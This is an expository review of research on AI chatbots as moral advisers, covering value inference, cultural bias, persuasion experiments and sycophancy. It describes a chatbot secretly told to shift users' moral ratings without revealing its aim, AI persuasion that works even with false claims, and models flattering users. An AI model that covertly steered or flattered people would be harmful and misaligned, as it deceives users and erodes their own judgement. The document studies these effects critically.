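The evidence on indecision is stronger, because each participant could choose to flip a coin. People did so fairly often, while the models rarely did, though Claude 3.5 Haiku did more than the others. Replacing the coin with options such as "I need more information" made little difference. Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, quotes Hosseini's suggestion that people may hesitate because they don't want to accept agency, so a coin flip doesn't always reflect careful thought. But if a chatbot firmly tells the daughter to go when thoughtful people would hesitate, she may wrongly conclude that her question was easy.

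Dickerson and colleagues also trained models on 3,960 choices by 132 people. Training raised Qwen-3-14B's accuracy at predicting further choices by the same people from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree's. After training, the models did flip coins, but usually in cases where the people had not. A model given a few examples of one person's choices could not recover that person's preferences. This is discouraging for Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's plan to model a surgeon's judgements, although they would use hundreds of examples. People also change their answers. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites several studies that found individuals' answers about kidneys diverse and unstable.

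Some of the models' decisiveness may come from how the question is asked. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026) found that models reproduce the range of human opinion better when asked what proportion of people would give each response. The daughter could likewise ask how people would divide over her choice. She should be careful with the answer, because the paper also found that models were poor at estimating their own error.

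### Moral norms in 48 countries

An estimate of people's views is useful to the daughter only if it is accurate for people like her family. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compares models' estimates of the moral norms of 48 nations with survey answers from 90,802 people. The full study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes it in detail.

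Participants had rated statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity from one to five. The researchers asked each model ten times per statement how the average person in each country would respond. The models overestimated moral concerns in countries such as the United States and Australia and underestimated them in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

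Language did not explain the pattern. The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in their own languages, and the models still underestimated non-Western moral concerns when prompted in those languages. But the main survey was online, so its participants may be more educated and globally connected than other people in their countries.

If the daughter's family were Moroccan, a chatbot might understate how strongly her relatives felt about the move. But even an accurate national average would be weak evidence of how her own father felt.

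This study tested OpenAI models only from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, along with versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini Pro. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) compared 20 models with two surveys, one covering 55 countries and the other 39. The best models followed the survey answers closely, but a gap remained between Western and non-Western countries. Newer models may have narrowed this gap, but they may not have closed it.

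### Reading values from a month of chat

Weeks of conversation with the daughter give a chatbot better evidence about her than her nationality does. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) studied 20 people from varied cultures and occupations who had texted a chatbot companion for a month, averaging about 159 exchanges each. Each person then spent two hours examining what an AI system had inferred from the conversations.

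The system drew a map of the topics a person had raised, grouped by areas of life such as work and leisure and linked to the messages they came from. It predicted the person's answers to a 57-item questionnaire on Schwartz's 19 values. It also tried to answer questions as the person would, and explained its reasoning.

The predictions matched people's own questionnaire answers moderately well overall, but the system consistently overestimated how much people valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. For the daughter, both errors would favour taking the job. People liked seeing themselves from outside and noticing connections between topics. They objected when the system made too much of a passing remark, missed cultural nuances or treated them as a type. When it spoke for them, they cared whether it matched the strength of their views as well as the content.

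Thirteen of the 20 left convinced that AI can understand human values. That is a high proportion given how moderate the match was, and the system's explanations may have helped persuade them. In one example, the system concluded that a user had not voted because they had complained of being bored at work on election day. The explanation sounds well founded because it draws on the user's own words, but a bored worker could have voted before or after their shift. Yun and colleagues warn that people may rely too much on explanations like this. They also fear "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of someone to deceive or misdirect them.

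With only 20 participants, the study can't show how common such misplaced trust would be. But it suggests that the daughter should ask which messages a claim about her is based on, and whether they would fit a different claim just as well.

### Fitting advice to a value profile

A system with an accurate profile of a person's values still has to decide which of them matter for a particular question. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) gave Schwartz's questionnaire to 959 Americans instead of inferring their values from chats. They tested 152 of the resulting profiles on 1,501 invented requests for advice in which two values conflict.

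Their method multiplies each value's importance to the person, relative to that person's own average, by its relevance to the question:

> priority = importance × relevance

A language model rates relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system then tells the advising model to favour the two values with the highest priority and to play down relevant values that matter less to the person. With some made-up numbers, the daughter's case might look like this:

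| Value | Importance to her | Relevance | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for people close to her | +1.2 | 1 | +1.2 |
| Achievement | +0.8 | 1 | +0.8 |
| Freedom to choose her own actions | +0.9 | 0.5 | +0.45 |
| Tradition | −0.4 | 1 | −0.4 |

The advice she got would draw on caring and achievement and play down tradition. But if freedom's relevance rating rose from 0.5 to 1, its priority would become 0.9 and freedom would replace achievement, so she might get rather different advice even though she hadn't changed.

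Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that selecting values like this matched responses to people's profiles better than giving the model the whole profile or only demographic facts. Results were best when they also trained a small set of extra weights for each value. Values such as achievement and power were the hardest to bring out, so the daughter's ambition might get less attention than it should, given her profile.

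The method treats a person's value profile as settled. Poole and Jahanbakhsh say they want responses to reflect the person's value priorities and aren't trying to predict the person's choices. This suits someone who wants advice consistent with what they already care about. It helps the daughter less, because she is partly asking whether tradition should matter more to her than it does. Lara and Deckers's complaint about advisers that never question their users' values applies here too.

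### Forecasting one life

The daughter also needs forecasts, and these tests mostly don't measure how well models make them. Galatolo and colleagues assumed that current models can identify an action's likely consequences and tested only the moral reasoning that follows.

Forecasting tournaments measure something closer to this skill. On sites such as Metaculus, entrants give probabilities for public events, and the organisers score them once the results are known. But an AI system could win such a tournament and still forecast the daughter's life badly. Public questions have agreed answers by a fixed date, and forecasters can look up relevant news and statistics. There are no such sources on her father's moods, and she and her brother may disagree about what counts as his doing well.

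Suppose 70% of people in her father's condition do well with a paid carer. One in five of them can't bear having strangers in the house, and only 30% of that group do well, compared with 80% of the rest. An adviser that told every family 70% would be right on average (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 80% = 70%), but if her father can't bear strangers, his chance is 30%. The adviser would have to learn that about him, probably from her, and she might not think to mention it.

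She also couldn't easily check the adviser's record. If she takes the job, she will never learn whether the adviser's forecast about staying was right. A forecast can change what happens, too. If the adviser warns that her father would be lonely, she might phone him every evening, so that he never becomes as lonely as it predicted.

### What the tests leave out

| Work | What the researchers measured | What they did not measure |
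|---|---|---|
| Galatolo and colleagues | Whether models can derive and apply moral requirements | Whether models foresee consequences |
| *MoReBench*; Zhu and Lazar | How many of the experts' points a model covers | Whether the advice follows from those points |
| Dickerson and colleagues | Agreement with people's choices about strangers | Whether the people chose well |
| Zewail and colleagues | Accuracy about national averages | Accuracy about an individual |
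| Yun and colleagues | Agreement with a questionnaire, and people's reactions | Whether people would stand by those values after reflection |
| Poole and Jahanbakhsh | Whether responses express a given profile | Whether the profile deserves to guide the person |

None of this work shows that using a chatbot helps people reflect better. Yun and colleagues came closest, because their participants looked at descriptions of their own values, but people can find a description striking without understanding themselves better. A direct test would follow people facing real decisions like the daughter's, some with an AI adviser and some without, and ask them months later whether they still accepted the reasons they had acted on.

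## Do conversations with AI change people's moral views, and for how long?

Researchers have more often tested whether talking to a chatbot changes people's moral views than whether it improves them. Krügel and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT's advice on a moral dilemma moved people's judgements towards whichever answer it gave. The experiments of 2026 used whole conversations with a chatbot, and their results seem to conflict. In some, people's views changed for weeks. In one, the change disappeared within the same session, and in another, there was no change in how much money people gave away.

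### Chatbots with a direction

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. The acts included a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly and a father requiring his son to become an airline pilot like him. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. Four of the conversations were about the act, and the other four were controls about something neutral, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

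The chatbot that discussed the acts was secretly instructed to shift each participant's rating and never to reveal the direction. It was to lower first ratings above 5 and raise those below 5, and it chose a direction at random for a rating of exactly 5. It mainly used questions and comparisons. To make someone more lenient, it brought up the pressures on the wrongdoer or the chance of undoing the harm. To make someone stricter, it brought up foreseeable harm and the duties of the wrongdoer's role.

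| What the chatbot did | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Talked about something neutral (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

According to the paper's abstract, the effect grew over the two weeks. But the changes between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant, so at most the effect held steady.

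People who give an extreme rating on one occasion tend to give a more moderate one later, even if nothing has happened in between. Because this chatbot nearly always pushed towards the middle of the scale, that drift would look like persuasion. Teng and colleagues checked for it by looking separately at the high and low ratings in the control condition. Neither moved during the five minutes, so the immediate effect looks real. Over the next two weeks, however, the high control ratings fell too, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed where they were. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between the two had narrowed, so some of the change they found after two weeks would probably have happened without the chatbot.

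Because the control was a chat about cats, the study also can't rule out that five minutes of thinking about an act from several angles might moderate an extreme rating, whoever asks the questions. An honest discussion of both sides could have ruled this out. Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants didn't notice the manipulation, because they rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, since people can find someone convincing and still notice being pushed.

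Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided the problem of drift towards the middle by building two GPT-4o chatbots with opposite outlooks. One reasoned from moral rules (deontology) and the other from overall consequences (utilitarianism). In the first study, 124 people answered 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with a randomly assigned chatbot and answered again. Two weeks after that, they answered alone again. Each person had about 50 exchanges with the chatbot, far more than in the Hong Kong experiment.

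Lyu and colleagues scored the answers with a method that Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski published in 2013. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce the better overall result, so a strict deontologist would reject it and a strict utilitarian would accept it. In the other ten, similar harms bring too little benefit, so both would reject them. The method calculates two scores:

> U (utilitarian) = share of harms rejected when the theories agree − share rejected when they conflict
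>
> D (deontological) = share rejected when they conflict ÷ (1 − U)

Suppose someone rejects nine of the ten harms when the theories agree and six of the ten when they conflict. Her U is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and her D is 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. If she later rejects only three in the conflict cases, her U doubles to 0.6 but her D falls only to 0.75. A count of rejected harms could not show that she had become much more concerned with consequences while staying nearly as attached to rules.

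Each chatbot moved the score that matched its own outlook and left the other roughly where it was. On the paper's rescaled scores, the shifts were about one standard deviation:

| Chatbot | Score | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Consequence-based | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

After two weeks, people had kept about 72% of the first shift and 81% of the second. This study had no group without AI, but each group serves as a comparison for the other, since a general drift in people's answers wouldn't push the two groups in different directions.

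Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments. That may be right, but the final test used the same dilemmas people had already talked through. Someone who discussed with a chatbot whether a son may leave his frail mother, and gave the same answer two weeks later, might have adopted a principle or might just remember what they said.

The second study offers some evidence that the influence can spread beyond the dilemmas to views on policy. Lyu and colleagues assigned 274 Americans to one of the chatbots or to answer the dilemmas alone, then asked everyone to imagine that their local government was considering 11 new policies. By raising people's deontological scores, the rule-based chatbot seems to have lowered agreement with ten of the policies and willingness to vote for all 11. The drops were about 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The policies included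 free choice on abortion, compulsory vaccination, a near-total ban on private guns and the torture of terrorists, so the shift wasn't consistently towards one political side. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who care more about not breaking moral rules become reluctant to approve any change that might break one. Since they presented every policy as new, they couldn't separate this reluctance from objections to the policies themselves.

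The consequence-based chatbot had no detectable effect of this kind, perhaps because people who focus on consequences can still disagree about what the consequences will be. The estimates for the rule-based chatbot depend partly on the correlation between deontological scores and policy views, which may reflect other differences between people that affect their politics. Still, someone might discuss a few moral dilemmas with a chatbot and come away slightly more opposed to a vaccination law that never came up.

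### Values can shift without a push

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice use one that no researcher has given a hidden aim or a single moral theory. Rahman and colleagues came closer to this ordinary use by instructing ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to help people think without recommending anything or advocating any value. Fifty people talked to each chatbot for up to ten minutes. Another 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma. This is a more demanding comparison than a chat about pets, because both groups received AI-written material about the problem, but only the chatbot users could reply to it.

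Everyone advised strangers on three dilemmas in a single session and completed part of Schwartz's values questionnaire after each. AI appeared only with the second dilemma. The researchers grouped the values into four broad kinds and calculated how far a person favoured personal over social ones:

> personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) ÷ 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) ÷ 2

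Openness to change covers values such as freedom and pleasure, and self-enhancement covers achievement and power. Conservation includes security and tradition, and self-transcendence is concern for other people and the wider world. The weights 4 and 3 are the number of questions about each of the two personal kinds of value.

After the conversations, personal focus had risen by 0.31 to 0.43 points more among people who talked with an AI than among those who read the fixed text. The standardised effects were small to medium, at 0.37 for Gemini, 0.46 for Claude and 0.51 for ChatGPT. All three AI groups began by favouring social values and ended up slightly favouring personal ones.

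Almost all of this came from self-enhancement. Concern for others also seemed to drop, but mostly because of how the scores work. The researchers subtracted each person's average rating from each of their ratings, since some people rate everything highly. Suppose the daughter rates caring for others at 5 both before and after a chat, but the chat makes her rate achievement higher, which raises her average from 4.2 to 4.4. Her adjusted score for caring falls from 0.8 to 0.6, although she cares as much as she did before. Achievement now matters more to her relative to caring, which may well affect her choice about the job.

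By the third dilemma, which people handled without AI, the difference from the fixed-text group was close to zero, between −0.06 and +0.08. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the conversation only brought some values to mind temporarily, and that its influence weakened over time. But the third dilemma also involved a new situation, which may have replaced the considerations raised in the chat. The shift might last longer if the daughter kept thinking about the same job offer all evening. To affect her reply to the employer, it would only need to last until she sent it.

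It is less clear why three chatbots from different companies moved people in the same direction. Rahman and colleagues point to research showing that commercial models tend to reflect the values of Western, educated and wealthy populations, which put more weight on autonomy and achievement, but they did not test this explanation directly. The chats also took nearly four minutes longer than reading the text, so part of the shift may have come from spending more time on the problem. People's opinions of the chatbot didn't predict how far their values moved, which suggests that liking or trusting an adviser is a poor guide to its influence.

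### When the decision costs money

Rahman and colleagues did not score which option people recommended, so their experiment does not show whether the shift in values changed anyone's advice, which matters for the daughter. Maier and colleagues measured a decision with real consequences. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of the prize to donate to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, some talked to ChatGPT-5.5, some to another participant and some to nobody.

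| Adviser | Average gift | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Another participant | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| None | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that AI advice has no effect. The researchers calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. The data fit "no difference" between AI and human advisers about five times better than a difference, but they fit "no difference" between AI and no adviser only 2.4 times better. So talking to the chatbot may still have reduced gifts by a few pounds.

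People found the chatbot much more convincing than the human advisers, and more rational and trustworthy. But this didn't lead them to give more or less, partly because the two kinds of adviser gave similar recommendations. When they named an amount, it averaged £36.70 for the chatbot and £35.90 for the humans. When the researchers asked the model to make the donation decision itself, it gave away all £97 in all 20 attempts, but in conversation it adapted to what people already had in mind. People may also have been reluctant to change the amount they had just said they meant to give, which strongly predicted their final donation.

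An AI told to persuade people can change what they do with money. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The researchers instructed the AI to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, participants gave about 21 pence more after talking to the AI and about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

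The instruction to raise money seems the most likely reason why this experiment found an effect and Maier and colleagues did not. But giving away part of a £1 bonus is also easier than giving away part of a possible £97, and the two experiments used different charities and models. An experiment that varied only the instruction would show how much it matters.

### Outarguing the experts

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested how much AI could change people's opinions on ten British policy questions. These opinions are political attitudes, which often depend on moral values but are distinct from them. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, while a control group discussed a neutral topic with a chatbot. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes, and the debaters chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research.

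| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their results was too small to be statistically significant. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of humans.

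Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short replies at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The average number of checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of humans and versions of the AI, those that made more claims persuaded people more.

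False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Whether people felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. People also tended to feel they had learned a lot when they heard inaccurate claims, just as they did with accurate ones. Anyone who uses a chatbot to reflect could therefore come away feeling much better informed than they are, as the daughter might after a long conversation about home care.

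### What is left after months

Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated their attitudes again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

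These figures and the earlier ones can't simply be combined to show that a change in views lasts two weeks and is mostly gone within a year, because the studies measured different things. Lyu and colleagues asked people again about dilemmas they had discussed at length, and Hackenburg and colleagues asked again about policies, so people in both studies could remember an argument about the same question. Rahman and colleagues measured broad priorities after a new problem, when there was nothing specific to remember. A judgement about a particular case may therefore last longer than a shift in general values, even though general values sound deeper. None of these studies shows what happens when people talk to a chatbot every day, which could renew an effect before it fades.

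### Attitudes, values and conduct

A person's view of a particular case, their stated values and their conduct can each change without the others. For example, Teng and colleagues also asked people in their experiment how severely the wrongdoers should be punished. The chatbot made people more lenient in judging how wrong an act was without significantly changing the punishment they wanted. When it pushed for strictness, their punishment ratings rose significantly only at the follow-up. Teng and colleagues note that the chatbot was trying to change ratings of wrongness, not punishment, and that people decide on punishment partly for reasons other than how wrong an act was.

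The daughter could change in any of these ways. She might decide that her cousin was wrong to leave an uncle without help, but still rank family and career as before. A conversation that focused on her prospects might lead her to rate achievement higher on a questionnaire without changing her view of her own case, because her father's fall last week outweighs everything else. Or she might become convinced that she should go, but not send the acceptance because she can't face telling her father.

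People's behaviour is usually harder to change than their ratings on a questionnaire, because acting differently means giving something up, such as the £20 they donate. Behaviour also depends on motives other than values, including habit, embarrassment and the wish to be consistent with what they said earlier. It can also change when values don't. Someone may give 50 pence to a charity because a skilled persuader asked, without coming to care more about its cause. A gift is therefore better evidence than a questionnaire that a conversation affected what someone did, but it isn't better evidence that the conversation affected their values.

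### Why the results differ

The experiments conflict less once their designs are side by side:

| Experiment | What the AI was for | What the researchers compared it with | What they measured again later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Moving a rating in a hidden direction | A chat about something neutral | The same acts |
| Lyu and colleagues | Reasoning from one moral theory | The opposite theory, or no AI | The same dilemmas |
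| Rahman and colleagues | Supporting thought without recommending | A fixed AI text on the same dilemma | General values, after a new dilemma |
| Maier and colleagues | Giving advice, with no side to take | A human adviser, or none | Nothing |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Persuading | Human persuaders, and a neutral chat | The same policies, and a new donation |

The AI's aim is probably the biggest reason the studies' results differ. People moved towards the AI's side when researchers gave it one, but when it had none, their priorities moved a little or their decisions stayed about the same. Any serious discussion of a topic will also look more powerful when compared with a chat about cats than with a text on the same topic. And an effect looks longer-lasting when researchers repeat the original question than when they ask a new one.

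The non-directive result still matters despite these differences. People can guard against an adviser that openly argues for a position. They have less reason to be on guard with one that only lists considerations, but even that kind moved people's values in a consistent direction for a while.

### A changed view and a better-considered one

Ratings can show that people's answers changed, but not why. In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a person who goes from 7 to 4 on a scale about immigration after a short talk with a chatbot. The person may have reconsidered the question, but the same change could also result from giving in to social influence, growing tired of the conversation or deferring to a partner that sounded authoritative.

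The experiment by Teng and colleagues illustrates the problem well, because they told the chatbot that its main goal was to make people's ratings "more justified and more reflective". People had to give reasons and think about considerations they had missed. But someone who first rated an act at 4 heard the case for condemning it, while someone who rated the same act at 6 heard the case for excusing it. Their starting rating determined which side they heard, regardless of the facts about the manager or the father. Similarly, Lyu and colleagues decided at random who would become more deontological and who more utilitarian. Each group may have learned something true about one side of the question. But a participant who feels sure that consequences matter most should probably become less sure on learning that a different random assignment would have left them more attached to rules.

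How long a view lasts is no better a test. A person can hold a mistaken view for years, and the results on false claims suggest that a persuasive conversation could cause this. If the daughter decided to move because a chatbot wrongly told her that people in her father's condition nearly always thrive with paid carers, she might stay convinced for months, but she would drop the view once she learned the facts.

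People can also come to understand their moral views better without their ratings changing. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues designed a chatbot called CONSIDER that argues against the user's position on a divisive issue. Their aim comes from John Stuart Mill, who held that meeting a serious opponent helps people understand their own view even when the opponent is wrong. A person who had always opposed euthanasia might give the same rating on a 1-to-7 scale after such a conversation, but be able for the first time to say whether they object to killing itself or to the pressure that a legal option could put on the sick.

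## Do AI advisers tell people what they want to hear?

In most of the experiments on moral persuasion, a chatbot moved people away from their starting view. A chatbot can also make people surer of the view they already hold. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A sycophantic chatbot may praise the daughter's courage if she says she has nearly decided to take the job, and her loyalty if she says she has nearly decided to stay. She would feel understood either way, but she wouldn't learn which decision she would stand by.

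### How training rewards agreement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines how developers usually train chatbots. They first train a language model on a very large body of text. Then they collect people's judgements about which answers are better and train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those judgements. They use its scores as the reward in further training, which makes high-scoring answers more common. If people rate agreement highly, the preference model learns to score it highly too, and the chatbot learns to agree.

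Even a slight preference for flattery can have a large effect. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20% of a model's draft replies to the daughter flatter her, and that the preference model always scores those drafts a little above the rest. If the developer generates N drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that it flatters her is:

> 1 − (1 − 0.2)^N

With one draft the chance is 20%, but with eight it is about 83%.

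Real preference models are less consistent than this. Sharma and colleagues used the same method to test one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 invented prompts that could lead Claude to take over a person's judgement, such as requests to be told what to do. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies barely changed the share that took over the person's judgement. The preference model wasn't causing the problem on these prompts, but it sometimes gave its highest score to one reply when a better one was available.

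Human ratings are also only part of modern training, which often includes artificial examples based on written principles. But ratings still matter, and people usually give them right after reading an answer. The daughter would rate the advice the evening she got it, months before she knew how the move had gone.

### Eleven models and human advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. They measured how often each one endorsed what a person had done or planned to do:

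> endorsement rate = replies that explicitly affirm the action ÷ replies that explicitly affirm it or explicitly do not

| What people wrote | Number | Human rate | Average for the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48 points higher |
| Reddit posts about conflicts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature | 6,560 | – | 47% |

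Overall, the models affirmed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. This seems to mean 49 percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. If so, the models endorsed the person's action in roughly 87% of the general cases where they took a clear position.

However, the typical model took a clear position on only 885 of the 3,027 general requests, and the rate excludes its other replies. The human answers to those requests came from highly rated Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same work. These people may be blunter than the daughter's friends would be.

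The Reddit result also has two possible explanations. A model that excuses the writer might be flattering them or might be lenient towards everybody. Researchers could tell which by describing the same quarrel from the other person's side and checking whether the model then excuses that person instead.

### What affirmation does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a conflict adapted from one of the Reddit posts and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Half of the participants got replies that affirmed what they had done. The table shows how their answers differed from the other half's, on scales from 1 to 7:

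| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Making amends included apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one.

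The comparison group always got disapproval. Cheng and colleagues left out neutral replies because they found that people often took them as approval. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from flattery making people surer and how much from criticism making them doubt themselves. In the imagined conflicts, the critical replies matched the Reddit community's verdict, but nobody had independently judged the conflicts in the live chats, so some of the people who became less sure may have been right.

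People nevertheless preferred the affirming replies. They rated these replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source more, and said they were more likely to return to it. Neither a warm tone nor a label saying the reply came from a human or an AI detectably changed the reply's effect on their judgement, although they trusted the source less when it was labelled as AI.

The affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is one reason people became less willing to make amends. A chatbot that kept telling the daughter she deserved the job might say little about her father or her brother, who may have to take over his care.

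### Agreement in real conversations

Evidence from everyday use comes mainly from Anthropic's studies of its own chatbot, Claude. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for more than facts. Claude models labelled the values that users and Claude expressed, so that no researcher had to read anyone's messages.

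Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2% of these conversations and mildly supported them in 14.5%. It reframed them in 6.6%, acknowledging the user's concern but offering another way of looking at it. It mildly resisted them in 2.4% and strongly resisted them in 3.0%. More than a third of the conversations had no clear user values to respond to. In the rest, Claude supported the user's values about two-thirds of the time and resisted them about one time in twelve.

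Huang and colleagues also counted mirroring, where the user and Claude express the same value, such as authenticity. Among exchanges where the user expressed a value, mirroring occurred in 20.1% of those where Claude was supportive, 15.3% of those where it reframed the user's values and 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted them. The researchers leave open whether mirroring is sycophancy or an appropriate response. Their method did not record who mentioned a value first, and people who ask for help with a plan usually want help that fits their aims.

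Strong resistance mostly occurred when users wanted something harmful, such as hacking techniques, and expressed values such as rule-breaking. The daughter's question involves neither. Reframing was more typical of conversations about personal wellbeing and relationships, so she would be more likely to hear a different perspective than open disagreement.

Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations from December 2025 for ones that could undermine a person's own judgement. One type, which they call "value judgment distortion potential", occurs when someone hands moral judgements to the AI, so that the AI's values could override their own. In a moderate case, a user might regularly ask Claude whether they are a good person. In a severe case, a user might say that they trust only Claude's ethical guidance.

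In its summary of the study, Anthropic puts severe cases at about 1 in 2,100 conversations, moderate ones at roughly 1 in 210 and mild ones at 1 in 70. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 severe cases daily. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

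In the moderate and severe cases, Claude most often judged someone's character, such as by calling a partner toxic. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts, with questions like "am I wrong", and seldom disputed them. This differs from ordinary flattery because a person may ask Claude to judge without knowing which answer they want. But Claude heard only the user's account, and a verdict based on one side of a quarrel will often favour the person who described it.

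Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. They might have rated a more careful answer at least as highly, but they weren't shown one, and people who leave ratings may be unusual. Ratings were below average when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that someone had made a judgement or taken an action at odds with their own values. But ratings were still above average when people seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it.

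### An adviser can flatter and still lean

A chatbot that tends to agree with its users can also favour some values over others. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used 5,728 dilemmas that other researchers had gathered from Reddit forums for advice on careers, friendship, and men's and women's lives. GPT-4o named the main value behind each of the two options in a dilemma, and Chen and colleagues grouped these values into four categories: exploration and growth, achievement and impact, security and stability, and benevolence and connection. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then each had to pick an option without giving reasons.

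A value's score is the average of how often it beat each of the other three:

> winning rate of a value = (wins against the second + wins against the third + wins against the fourth) ÷ 3

Each term is the share of dilemmas between the value and one other value that the first value won. In an invented example, if benevolence won 40% of its dilemmas with growth, 45% with security and 41% with achievement, its winning rate would be 42%. A rate of 50% would mean that a model had no overall leaning for or against benevolence.

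Benevolence and connection had the lowest rate in all three models. Exploration and growth beat both that category and security, and its lead over security was larger in career advice than in the women's forum. Two earlier studies had similar findings. Rahman and colleagues found that chatbots temporarily moved people towards personal values, and the system Yun and colleagues studied underestimated how much people valued tradition.

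But Chen and colleagues had no human choices to compare with the models'. People may be most likely to post about a friendship when it has already gone badly, and the caring option could often be the worse one in such cases. Sensible human advisers might then have leaned the same way. Giving each option a single value also simplifies the choice, since the daughter could take the job partly to pay for her father's care.

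If the leaning carries over to ordinary advice, both it and sycophancy would favour the job when she opens by saying that she wants to go. If she says instead that she wants to stay, the two would conflict, and the chatbot might praise her devotion while suggesting that she "keep growing". She would therefore learn less from its support for going than from its support for staying.

### Why agreement can feel like self-discovery

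The daughter can check a claim about the cost of home care against a price list, but to judge a description of what matters most to her, she has to rely partly on whether it seems right. A flattering description is likely to seem right. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called the affirming models "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, the effect was stronger among people who considered their adviser more objective.

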